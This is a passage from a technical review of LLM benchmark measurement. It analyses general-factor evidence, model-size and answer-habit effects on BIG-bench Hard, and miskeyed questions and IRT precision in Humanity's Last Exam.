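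Weak agreement does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because a label such as "bias", for example, may cover several unrelated behaviours. The researchers assigned the concept labels themselves, from descriptions that were often vague. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, so a strong general factor could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

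### What a general factor could be

The correlational evidence for a general factor in capability tests is strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor accounting for 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models, with every loading above 0.76. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns reviews, found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. A model's score on one broad capability benchmark therefore predicts its score on another well, and a single number can be a reasonable summary for a rough ranking.

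The number of factors is less settled. Zhu's review includes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight. The second analysis used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 and tends to keep more than parallel analysis does. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) suggests that one general trait may not be enough even within MMLU.

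The range of models in the panel also affects the result. Suppose each task's score is general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the variance of ability across the panel is 4, two tasks correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. In a panel of similar frontier models, where the variance of ability is 0.5, the same tasks correlate at 0.33. A panel ranging from small, old models to large, recent ones will therefore tend to show a strong general factor, partly because of model size. On Zhu's leaderboard, release date accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but it remained dominant.

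In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the fall could easily be noise. Krakauer describes the small-sample results as provisional.

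Even a large and stable factor need not be a single ability inside the models. Krakauer separates a statistical general factor, which summarises correlations, from a psychological one, which causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a statistical factor can exist without a psychological one. If there were 100 unrelated small skills of equal importance, and each benchmark drew on a random 80 of them, any two benchmarks would share about 64 skills and their scores would correlate at about 64/80, or 0.80. A factor analysis would then find a dominant general factor although no general ability exists. Overlapping training data, or skills that help one another to develop, could also produce such a factor without a general ability.

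These accounts can predict the same correlations, so finding that one structure fits better does not show which account is right. Their predictions differ more about what happens when a developer changes a model. If one ability drives all the scores, training that raises it should improve every benchmark. If the scores correlate only because the benchmarks need some of the same small skills, training one skill should improve only the benchmarks that use it.

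## BIG-bench Hard: task structure, model size and answer format

BIG-bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the set was released in 2022. Thousands of models have since answered its questions on a public leaderboard, so researchers can use it to study why scores on different tasks are correlated. One possible explanation is that the tasks draw on a shared ability. Two recent studies examine two others, that larger models may do better at almost everything and that models may favour particular answers whatever the question.

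### From 204 tasks to 23

Besides the comparison with people, Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled BBH, required each task to have more than 100 examples and a simple scoring rule, either exact match or multiple choice, according to Kearns. They then randomly drew up to 250 questions from each task. Two tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in three sizes with 250 questions each, which brings the total to 6,511.

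Choosing tasks only because models fail them would also collect tasks with wrong answer keys. The human baseline reduced this risk, because human raters would usually fail those tasks too. The other requirements excluded small tasks and unusual formats, so BBH is less varied than BIG-bench as a whole.

No published study appears to fit IRT item by item to all 204 BIG-bench tasks. Some tasks are programs or give partial credit, so researchers would have to decide how to convert their results to zeros and ones. BBH is the closest substitute, but the Open LLM Leaderboard ran it as multiple choice, and its data lack three tasks that call for a written answer: closing a sequence of brackets, multi-step arithmetic and sorting words.

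BBH no longer separates the leading models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models had passed 90% and that developers had stopped including BBH in their latest evaluation reports. It also criticises BBH because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and some tasks have shortcuts. For example, a drawing with three line commands in the geometry task is always a triangle. Random guessing would score about 30% on the 19 tasks that Kearns analysed.

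Developers still use BBH to compare base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports scores between 86.1% and 87.5% for three of them. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests its models on the leaderboard's version of BBH.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each BBH task with a harder one that tests a similar skill, and revised the new tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Making a task harder sometimes changed what it tested. Models could solve long logical expressions by writing a line of Python, so the team replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". The task now requires factual knowledge as well as logic.

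In early 2025, the best model on the new benchmark, o3-mini, answered 54.2% of the questions correctly. The team reported a lower main score of 44.8% because they used the harmonic mean, which very low task scores pull down. For two tasks with scores of 76% and 4%, the harmonic mean is 7.6%, while the ordinary average is 40%. An open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, has since scored 74.4% on the benchmark.

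### How much of the correlation comes from size

Kearns compared how 4,395 leaderboard models ranked on each pair of 19 BBH tasks. The mean rank correlation was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between penguins in a table and coloured objects, which both involve looking up attributes in a list. The lowest was 0.11, between sports understanding and Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

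To estimate the effect of model size, Kearns fitted a 3PL curve to each task's scores, using the logarithm of the model's parameter count in place of ability and fixing the floor at the guessing rate. Size accounted for 12% of the variance in scores on Web of Lies, the lowest share, and 52% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous edits to names, the highest. Kearns then subtracted each curve's predictions from the scores and correlated the residuals, which reduced the mean correlation to 0.48.

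That fall understates the role of size. If size accounts for a share *R*² of the variance in each of two tasks, it contributes *R*² to their correlation, *r*. Removing it also removes variance from both tasks, so the new correlation is

(r − R²)/(1 − R²)

A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.31, near the middle of the range Kearns found. Size therefore accounts for roughly half of the average correlation. The other half may reflect shared ability, or factors that the parameter count leaves out, such as the amount and quality of training data.

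Parallel analysis suggested five factors in the original scores and six after the correction for model size, although the sixth was marginal. The correction reduced the largest component's share of the variance from 62% to 49%, but a strong common factor remained.

### The factor studies that Kearns answers

Burnell and colleagues (2023), whose work Kearns reviews, analysed 29 models on HELM and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension explained the most variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26.

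Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed redundant models from a set of 3,862 on a leaderboard, leaving 591. They tried to group the tests according to a theory of human intelligence but couldn't get an acceptable fit, so they settled on a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, and model size explained 25% of the variation in that factor.

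Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or training compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced these inputs with three principal components of benchmark scores and predicted performance on complex tasks better than they could with compute or parameter counts. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance in the benchmark scores.

Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in all three studies was mostly a proxy for model size. Ilić and Gignac's data support this only weakly, since size explains just 25% of the variation in their general factor.

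### Putting size into the model

An ordinary factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of abilities plus an error specific to the task. The "structured capabilities" model in Kearns's thesis adds an equation for each ability:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

The coefficient *w* can differ between abilities, and the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability.

Kearns also wanted scores to follow a logistic curve, but the software could fit only straight lines. The solution was to transform each score *y* first, using the guessing rate *c*:

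log((y − c)/(1 − y))

On a two-option task, this turns a score of 75% into 0 and a score of 90% into 1.39. The transformation stretches differences near the guessing rate, so going from 51% to 52% adds 0.71, while going from 75% to 76% adds only 0.08. With 250 questions, luck alone typically moves a guessing model's score by about 3 points, so it magnifies noise in the weakest models' results. The transformation is also undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate.

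The table compares five-factor models with and without size, both fitted to the transformed scores. SRMR measures the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations. AIC and BIC combine the likelihood with a penalty for each extra parameter.

| Index | Without size | With size | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1,547 | 2,127 | Lower |
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
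| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

The ordinary factor model does better on the first four indices, and the structured model does better on AIC and BIC. Kearns concludes that the structured model is more parsimonious. But the structured model is the ordinary factor model with five size coefficients added. Its advantage on AIC and BIC therefore confirms the accepted view that a language model's size helps predict its scores.

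The worse fit on the other indices is more informative. The reported RMSEA values imply 86 degrees of freedom without size and 100 with it. The difference is 14 because the structured model uses only five coefficients to relate size to 19 tasks. The misfit, χ², rises by 580, which suggests that size affects some tasks in ways the five abilities don't capture.

Kearns also argues that including model size shows the dominant factor to be illusory, but transforming the scores had already split that factor. In the ordinary model of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the ordinary model of the transformed scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The structured model, which includes size, gave almost the same shares (41%, 36% and 14%). The factors may also correlate with one another, so a general ability could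 still lie behind them.

The factors are hard to name with confidence. One involves counting and simple parsing, and its scores start to rise in small models. Another involves sarcasm, humour and causal judgement, and its scores rise at larger model sizes. A third involves tracking many steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Tasks that start to improve at the same model size will correlate for that reason alone, so the factors may partly reflect difficulty rather than content.

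### Predicting a task from the others

Kearns then hid one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. For each hidden task, Kearns fitted a regression of scores on abilities to the 80% of models that scored lowest on that task, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scale, with and without the task that was hardest to predict.

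| Basis of the prediction | All 19 tasks | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70% of its total advantage came from Temporal Sequences. Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), using a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors task by task is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18). Kearns did not include the ordinary factor model in this test, so we can't tell from these results whether adding size improves prediction.

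Both methods that used other tasks beat model size alone on every hidden task. This is good evidence that the tasks share something parameter count doesn't measure, whether or not it is a single ability.

### A map of models and questions

Scores on whole tasks do not show differences between questions in the same task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,348 leaderboard models on 5,761 BBH items in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deduction.

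The latent space item response model (LSIRM) describes such differences by placing models and items on a shared map. It starts from the 1PL and subtracts the distance between the model and the item:

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b − distance

A model with an ability (θ) of 2 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 if its distance from the item is 1, but a 27% chance if the distance is 3. Two models with the same θ can therefore succeed on different items. Because distance can only lower the chance of success, a model far from most items needs a higher θ to get the same score as a closer model. Luo and colleagues rank models by θ minus each model's average distance from the items.

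The map has two dimensions, and the fit uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Clusters on the map can be meaningful, but its axes are not, because rotating the map does not change the fit. In the Navigation task, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" form one cluster, and the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes" form another.

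To measure this pattern, Luo and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and calculated the share, *O*, with the same correct answer. They compared it with *N*, the average share after shuffling the answers within each task:

alignment = (O − N)/(1 − N)

In Navigation, *N* is about 0.51, so if 90% of neighbours shared an item's answer, alignment would be about 0.80. The second column of figures below comes from the basic LSIRM. The last two columns come from versions that also estimate how well each model does on items with a given correct answer, either across all tasks or separately in each task.

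| Type of correct answer | Items | Basic LSIRM | With answer effects | With answer effects for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letter | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Number | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The clearest individual cases are in Web of Lies, where the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% look like random guessing. A model of any size that always gives the same answer will score about 50% on this task, which may be one reason model size predicted Web of Lies scores so poorly in Kearns's data.

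Answer habits can also make sound questions look faulty. In Navigation, a model that always answers "No" scores 58%, and one that always answers "Yes" scores 42%. If a panel contains many models of both kinds, "Yes" items will tend to have negative item–rest correlations within the task, even though their answer keys are correct. If most of a task's flagged items have the same correct answer, a reviewer should check the models' answer habits before suspecting the answer key.

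### Three ways of scoring a question

Luo and colleagues tested whether the clusters depend on how evaluators score the answers. They gave 18 open-weight models 2,399 items from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR under three protocols. Suppose a question asks which of four animals is a mammal, and the correct option is "bottlenose dolphin".

| Protocol | What the model sees | What the evaluator compares |
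|---|---|---|
| Text scoring without labels | The four names | The probability of each name |
| Text scoring with labels | The names, labelled A to D | The probability of each name |
| Label scoring | The names, labelled A to D | The probability of each label |

The second and third protocols use identical prompts. Scoring the labels instead of the text raised alignment by 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095) with 17 of the models and by 0.091 with all 18. Showing the labels while still scoring the text did not increase alignment, so it was the scoring rule that strengthened the clusters.

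The comparison has two limits. First, the evaluator summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option, which penalises longer names, while the labels are all about the same length. The switch therefore changes the effect of length as well as the effect of labels. Second, the main comparison covers only questions with at least three options, so it excludes the yes/no questions, where the strongest clusters in BBH were found.

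In another check, Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels but kept the options in the same order. Models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time, so a fixed preference for one letter doesn't usually explain a model's choices. Some models may prefer a position, such as first in the list, and this check can't separate that from a preference for the option's content.

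### Removing the answer-related part

A version of Luo and colleagues' statistical model adds an answer effect for each combination of AI model and correct answer. An AI model that does unusually well when the correct answer is "Yes" gets a positive effect for "Yes". The analyst can then rank the AI models with or without each AI model's average effect.

Removing the answer-related part changed some models' ranks by hundreds of places. A fine-tune of Phi-3-mini fell from 396th to 814th, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 344th to 97th. Their totals differed by only 14 correct answers, although exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. Across all 1,348 models, the median change was 61 places, or 22 when the answer effects could differ between tasks.

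These changes depend on where we choose to set the zero of the answer effects. Adding a constant to all of a model's answer effects and subtracting it from θ leaves every predicted probability the same, so the data don't determine where zero is. Suppose 90 items have the answer A and 10 have the answer B, and a model's log-odds of success are 1 on the A items and −1 on the B items. If we set the zero so that the two effects average zero, θ is 0 and the effects are +1 and −1. The average effect over the 100 items is then +0.8, and removing it lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0. If we instead make the effects average zero over the 100 items, θ is 0.8 and the effects are +0.2 and −1.8, so removing their average leaves the score at 0.8.

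Luo and colleagues gave each of the 41 possible answers equal weight. The object-counting task has 17 different numerical answers, so it gets 41% of the weight in setting the zero point but has only 4% of the items. The DeepSeek model got 61% of its items right and the Phi model 39%, which helps explain why the adjustment favours DeepSeek. If the effects had to average zero over the items, removing them would not change any model's rank. The large changes in rank are therefore better evidence of how much the choice of weights matters than of the models' true order.

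Fitting label effects and leaving them out of the score also lowered the rank correlation between label scoring and text scoring, from 0.98 to 0.88 across 17 models. Text scoring isn't a perfect standard, but agreement should have risen if the adjustment had only removed an artefact of the labels.

### Noise or part of performance

Whether a model's tendency towards certain answers should affect its score depends on what the score is for. If a company's software will read the model's option letters, a preference for A will cause real mistakes, so it belongs in the score. The preference may exist only in the test if people will read the model's written answers instead. Luo and colleagues also argue that a preferred ranking needs a stated target, such as performance under the protocol that a deployed system will use.

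A difference in accuracy between "Yes" and "No" items can also reflect ability. In Navigation, a model that loses track of the moves will usually calculate a final position different from the start and answer "No". It will then get most "No" items right despite having the wrong position, and most "Yes" items wrong. Treating this pattern as a bias towards "No" would remove evidence that the model can't follow the route.

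For yes/no tasks, evaluators can avoid fitting a correction by using a simpler method: calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", then average the two. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma would both get 50% on Web of Lies, while a third model, calme, would get about 92%. A model that always answers "No" would get 50% on Navigation instead of 58%. For questions with more options, evaluators can vary the order of the options and average the results. Neither method requires an arbitrary zero point.

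Answer habits don't fully explain the map. In a separate test with 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid some responses and predicted them from ability, difficulty and task-specific answer effects. Adding the map raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result from about 70% to 72%. This small improvement appeared in all ten versions of the test.

### From older models to current ones

Both studies use open-weight models from a leaderboard that stopped accepting submissions in March 2025. The leaderboard compared the probabilities of the answer options, without letting models reason first. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's developers trained it to reason at length before answering, so its 56% on BBH is a poor guide to how it performs in normal use. Current models usually write out their reasoning, and their answer habits may therefore be weaker or take a different form.

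Size is also harder to define for current models. Many are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while the base version of V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Their BBH scores are 87.5% and 86.9%. The gap is wider on the harder replacement tasks, at 29.8% against 25.4%, so the small gap on BBH may partly reflect a lack of hard questions. Several leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, which rules out an analysis like Kearns's.

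Reasoning may also have changed which tasks correlate with each other. Kazemi and colleagues compared o3-mini, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, a general-purpose one, on the harder tasks. o3-mini scored 68.5% to GPT-4o's zero on finding meeting times that satisfy several calendars, but 24% to GPT-4o's 38.5% on recognising sarcasm. A single ability cannot explain both results if scores on every task rise with it. This is only one pair of models, but if the pattern is common, BBH's tasks will correlate more weakly in a panel that mixes reasoning models with older ones.

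## Humanity's Last Exam: faulty questions, subject scores and precision

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), like BIG-bench Hard, selected material that models failed, but it selected single questions instead of whole tasks. Its reviewers didn't have to solve a question before accepting it, so they could miss a wrong answer key.

### How the exam was built

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question. Software tested each one on several leading models of the time. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers commented on these, and the organisers chose the final set. Reviewers didn't have to check a contributor's full solution if that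 would take more than five minutes.

The public exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. About 76% ask for a short answer and the rest are multiple-choice. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and engineering only 4%.

Scores started low because of the filter. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives 8.3% as the best result at launch and 48.4% as the record in February 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic's figures as reported by the software company Vellum.

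Refusals complicate such comparisons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent run in which the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. If the run counted refusals as failures, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered, close to the 57.8% Anthropic reported for it without tools.

### Why the filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong answer key, and models fail 20% of the sound questions and 95% of the miskeyed ones, where a correct answer doesn't match the key.

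| | Submitted | Models fail | Share of accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miskeyed | 50 | 47.5 | 20% |
| Sound | 950 | 190 | 80% |

The filter raises the error rate from 5% to 20% without adding any errors. It multiplies the odds that a question is miskeyed by the ratio of the failure rates on miskeyed and correctly keyed questions, 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The odds therefore rise from 1:19 to 1:4.

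Better models increase the share of accepted questions that are miskeyed. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, half of the accepted questions would be miskeyed. Human review helps, but if reviewers rejected half of the miskeyed questions in the table and none of the sound ones, 11% of the remaining questions would still be miskeyed. Contributors could also reword a question and try again, and the new wording might make every model fail only because it was accidentally ambiguous.

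### What HLE-Verified changed

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation separately, and several models attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

When a question seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and a final reviewer chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

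Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the author's explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so it does not follow that 73% of the exam was wrong. The published results allow a rough estimate of the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on those questions and 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

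The label "uncertain" often reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities went into the uncertain group. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers wrong and marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities uncertain.

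Some corrections are also open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question is how often a model accepts its own proposals when it plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

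On the text-only questions, revision raised most models' scores by 7 to 10 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 11.5. The seven models stayed in the same order, except that the revision broke a tie. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes 26% of the questions changed.

| Model | All questions, original | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
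| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The changed questions became easier than the unchanged ones, especially for Grok 4.1. The filter could explain this, since a question that passed it because of a wrong answer key didn't have to be hard. But models also helped to propose the repairs, so some new answers may be the ones that models tend to give. The four models' scores differ by only 9 points on the repaired questions, compared with 24 on the unchanged ones, which is consistent with most models sharing those answers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's own model, gained 8.2 points, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

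### Why other audits give different error rates

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research. The audit combined human review with automated analysis and found published evidence against 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% based on a single reviewer. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

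Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 short-answer physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample of this size, the true error rate for similar questions could plausibly be from 10% to 25%. They also dropped 11 questions during labelling, some because they were badly posed. One question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

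A larger physics audit found many more faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. The model failed every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to faulty questions or answers, four to the grader and eight to the model.

| Questions | What counted as a fault | Rate |
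|---|---|---|
| Public exam, organisers' estimate | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Biology, chemistry and health, organisers' review | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| Chemistry and biology, FutureHouse | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Physics, 99 short-answer questions | Answer incorrect or unphysical | 16% |
| Physics, 202 text-only questions | Any fault in the question or answer | at least 43% |

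The last rate is "at least" 43% because nobody reviewed the 104 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right. It is the highest partly because it counts ambiguous questions and questions with missing assumptions. The reviewers, who were physics PhD students, saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Of the 84 HLE questions that two people reviewed, 60 got the same label from both, and a third review settled the rest.

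Some of the errors are beyond dispute. One official answer is −√2 for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either. The question's author did the algebra correctly until the last step, which should have given 2 − √2.

After removing the 86 questions, Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol again, and its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise comes from the deletions. Removing 86 failed questions from a set of 202 raises a score of 47.3% to 82.3% without a single new correct answer. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers' labels. The selection of questions for review also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because only questions it had failed could be deleted. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0.

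Some of the remaining failures are real mistakes. In a question about diagrams in particle physics, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, which is 192, but the model added their reciprocals. In a matrix of zeros and ones, this failure looks the same as the one caused by the −√2 key.

### An IRT study with 29 models

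*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, July 2026) appears to be the first IRT analysis of the exam. It covers the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the exam, because software can score these without a language model as judge. The questions have 2 to 21 options.

They ran 37 models and kept the 29 that had usable answers to at least 95% of the questions. Safety filters, failed runs and rate limits caused most of the missing answers. They counted the 90 missing answers left in the final matrix (0.73% of its entries) as wrong. They also limited most responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning.

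All 29 models failed 85 of the 513 questions, and removing these left 428. Sharma and colleagues attribute the 85 failures to extreme difficulty, but difficulty alone does not fully explain such failures on multiple-choice questions. If 29 models guessed independently among five options, the chance that all of them would miss is 0.8²⁹, or about 0.15%, so we would expect this on about one of the 513 questions. Even with ten options, we would expect it on about 24. Either a wrong option attracted nearly all the models or the official answer was wrong, and the entry filter selects for both kinds of question.

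The researchers fitted a 2PL model by joint maximum likelihood. With only 29 answers per question, many of the curves had no stable slope. Between 14% and 26% of the discriminations exceeded 5, depending on the starting values, and the researchers capped these at 5. The median discrimination was 1.49 and the median difficulty was 0.41. Exact values changed between runs, but broad patterns, such as which subjects were hardest and which models ranked highest, did not.

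The models' ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.857 with their plain accuracy. The two rankings differ because the 2PL weights questions by discrimination, so a question at the cap counts 3.4 times as much as a typical one. The questions whose discrimination the data constrained least therefore had the most influence on the ability estimates. The 2PL also has no floor on the probability of a correct answer, although models can guess the answers to these questions.

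### Whether the eight subjects measure different abilities

HLE sorts its questions into eight subjects, and people often treat a model's subject scores as measures of separate abilities. Twenty-nine models were too few for a confirmatory factor analysis, so Sharma and colleagues used four simpler statistics.

They first treated each question as a point whose coordinates are the 29 models' results, so questions solved by the same models lie close together. If the subjects needed different abilities, questions from one subject should cluster. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three main directions of variation. They also checked whether questions from the same subject remained more strongly correlated after the fit, whether a model's ability in one subject matched its overall ability, and whether subjects ranked the models in the same order.

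Chance alone produces some apparent structure, so the researchers simulated sets of answers to compare with these numbers. Each set contained answers from 29 models to 428 questions, generated using the fitted difficulties and discriminations. In some sets, a single ability determined all the answers. In others, the subjects fell into two or three groups, each with its own ability, and the researchers varied the correlation between these abilities. One version separated mathematics, physics, chemistry, computing and engineering from the other three subjects.

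The last column of the table gives the statistic's power, which is how often it detected separate abilities in simulations where those abilities were correlated at 0.8. Where the two-group and three-group versions gave different results, the table shows both.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Power at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by subject labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
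| Extra correlation within subjects, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55% or 72% |
| Lowest correlation between subject ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 21% or 17% |
| Median rank correlation between accuracy in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26% or 31% |

The 3.5% is well within the range that a single ability produces, since it would have had to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities. This statistic usually detects separate abilities when they are correlated at 0.8 or less, so the result is good evidence against groups of subjects that differ that much. It is much weaker evidence against smaller differences, because the statistic detected abilities correlated at 0.9 only about a third of the time.

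The simulations also can't rule out abilities that span several subjects. For example, models might differ in how well they recall obscure facts and how well they carry out long calculations, and most subjects contain questions of both kinds. The researchers also didn't simulate a separate ability for each of the eight subjects.

The fourth statistic, by contrast, is evidence against a single ability. The models' rankings agreed less across subjects than in 99.4% of the simulations with one ability. This result would still be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. A correlation of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at about 0.5 or 0.6, but the first statistic detected abilities that distinct in nearly every simulation. Neither a single ability nor the simulated groups accounts for both results. The models may have individual strengths in particular subjects that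 don't follow those groups.

The small number of questions is a more immediate problem for comparing subject scores. The analysis included only 26 physics and 18 engineering questions. If a model gets 20% of the physics questions right, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Precision for the strongest models

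The fitted test information is highest at an ability of −0.35, close to most models in the panel. It falls sharply above an ability of 0, where only the two or three strongest models are. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest estimated ability. Sharma and colleagues conclude that this part of HLE may not separate the leading models well, and that this problem will grow as models improve.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the height of the curve depends heavily on the cap. An item's peak information is a²/4, which is 6.25 for an item with a discrimination of 5 and 0.56 for one at the median. With a cap of 10, each item whose estimate exceeded the cap would contribute up to 25. The standard errors derived from the curve are therefore unreliable.

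Removing the 85 questions that every model failed also affects the result. The exam can measure stronger models better than the curve indicates if those questions are sound, but not if the questions have wrong answer keys.

Engineering questions provided 69% of their information above θ = 0, the largest share of any subject, compared with about 41% for mathematics and the humanities. The engineering estimate comes from 18 questions with the lowest median discrimination of any subject, so it is weak evidence for adding more engineering questions.

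### What faulty questions do to the fitted curves

Analysts usually recognise a wrong answer key when success on a question falls as ability rises. HLE's filter hides many of these falling curves because it rejected most questions on which the models of the time matched the official answer, right or wrong. A miskeyed question that passed the filter is therefore likely to have almost no successes at any ability, so it looks like a very hard question, and Land and Bikel's forced-ceiling test can't distinguish the two.

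Sharma and colleagues report discriminations from 0 to 5. None are negative, so their software may have fitted flat curves to any questions with falling curves that passed the filter.

The HLE-Verified scores show roughly how far a fault can shift a question's estimated difficulty. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer changed. Under a 1PL in which all these questions are equally difficult, that rise corresponds to a fall in difficulty of about 1.9 units. For the other AI models, the fall is between 1.4 and 2.4 units. An exam with many such faults therefore appears to have more hard questions than it does.

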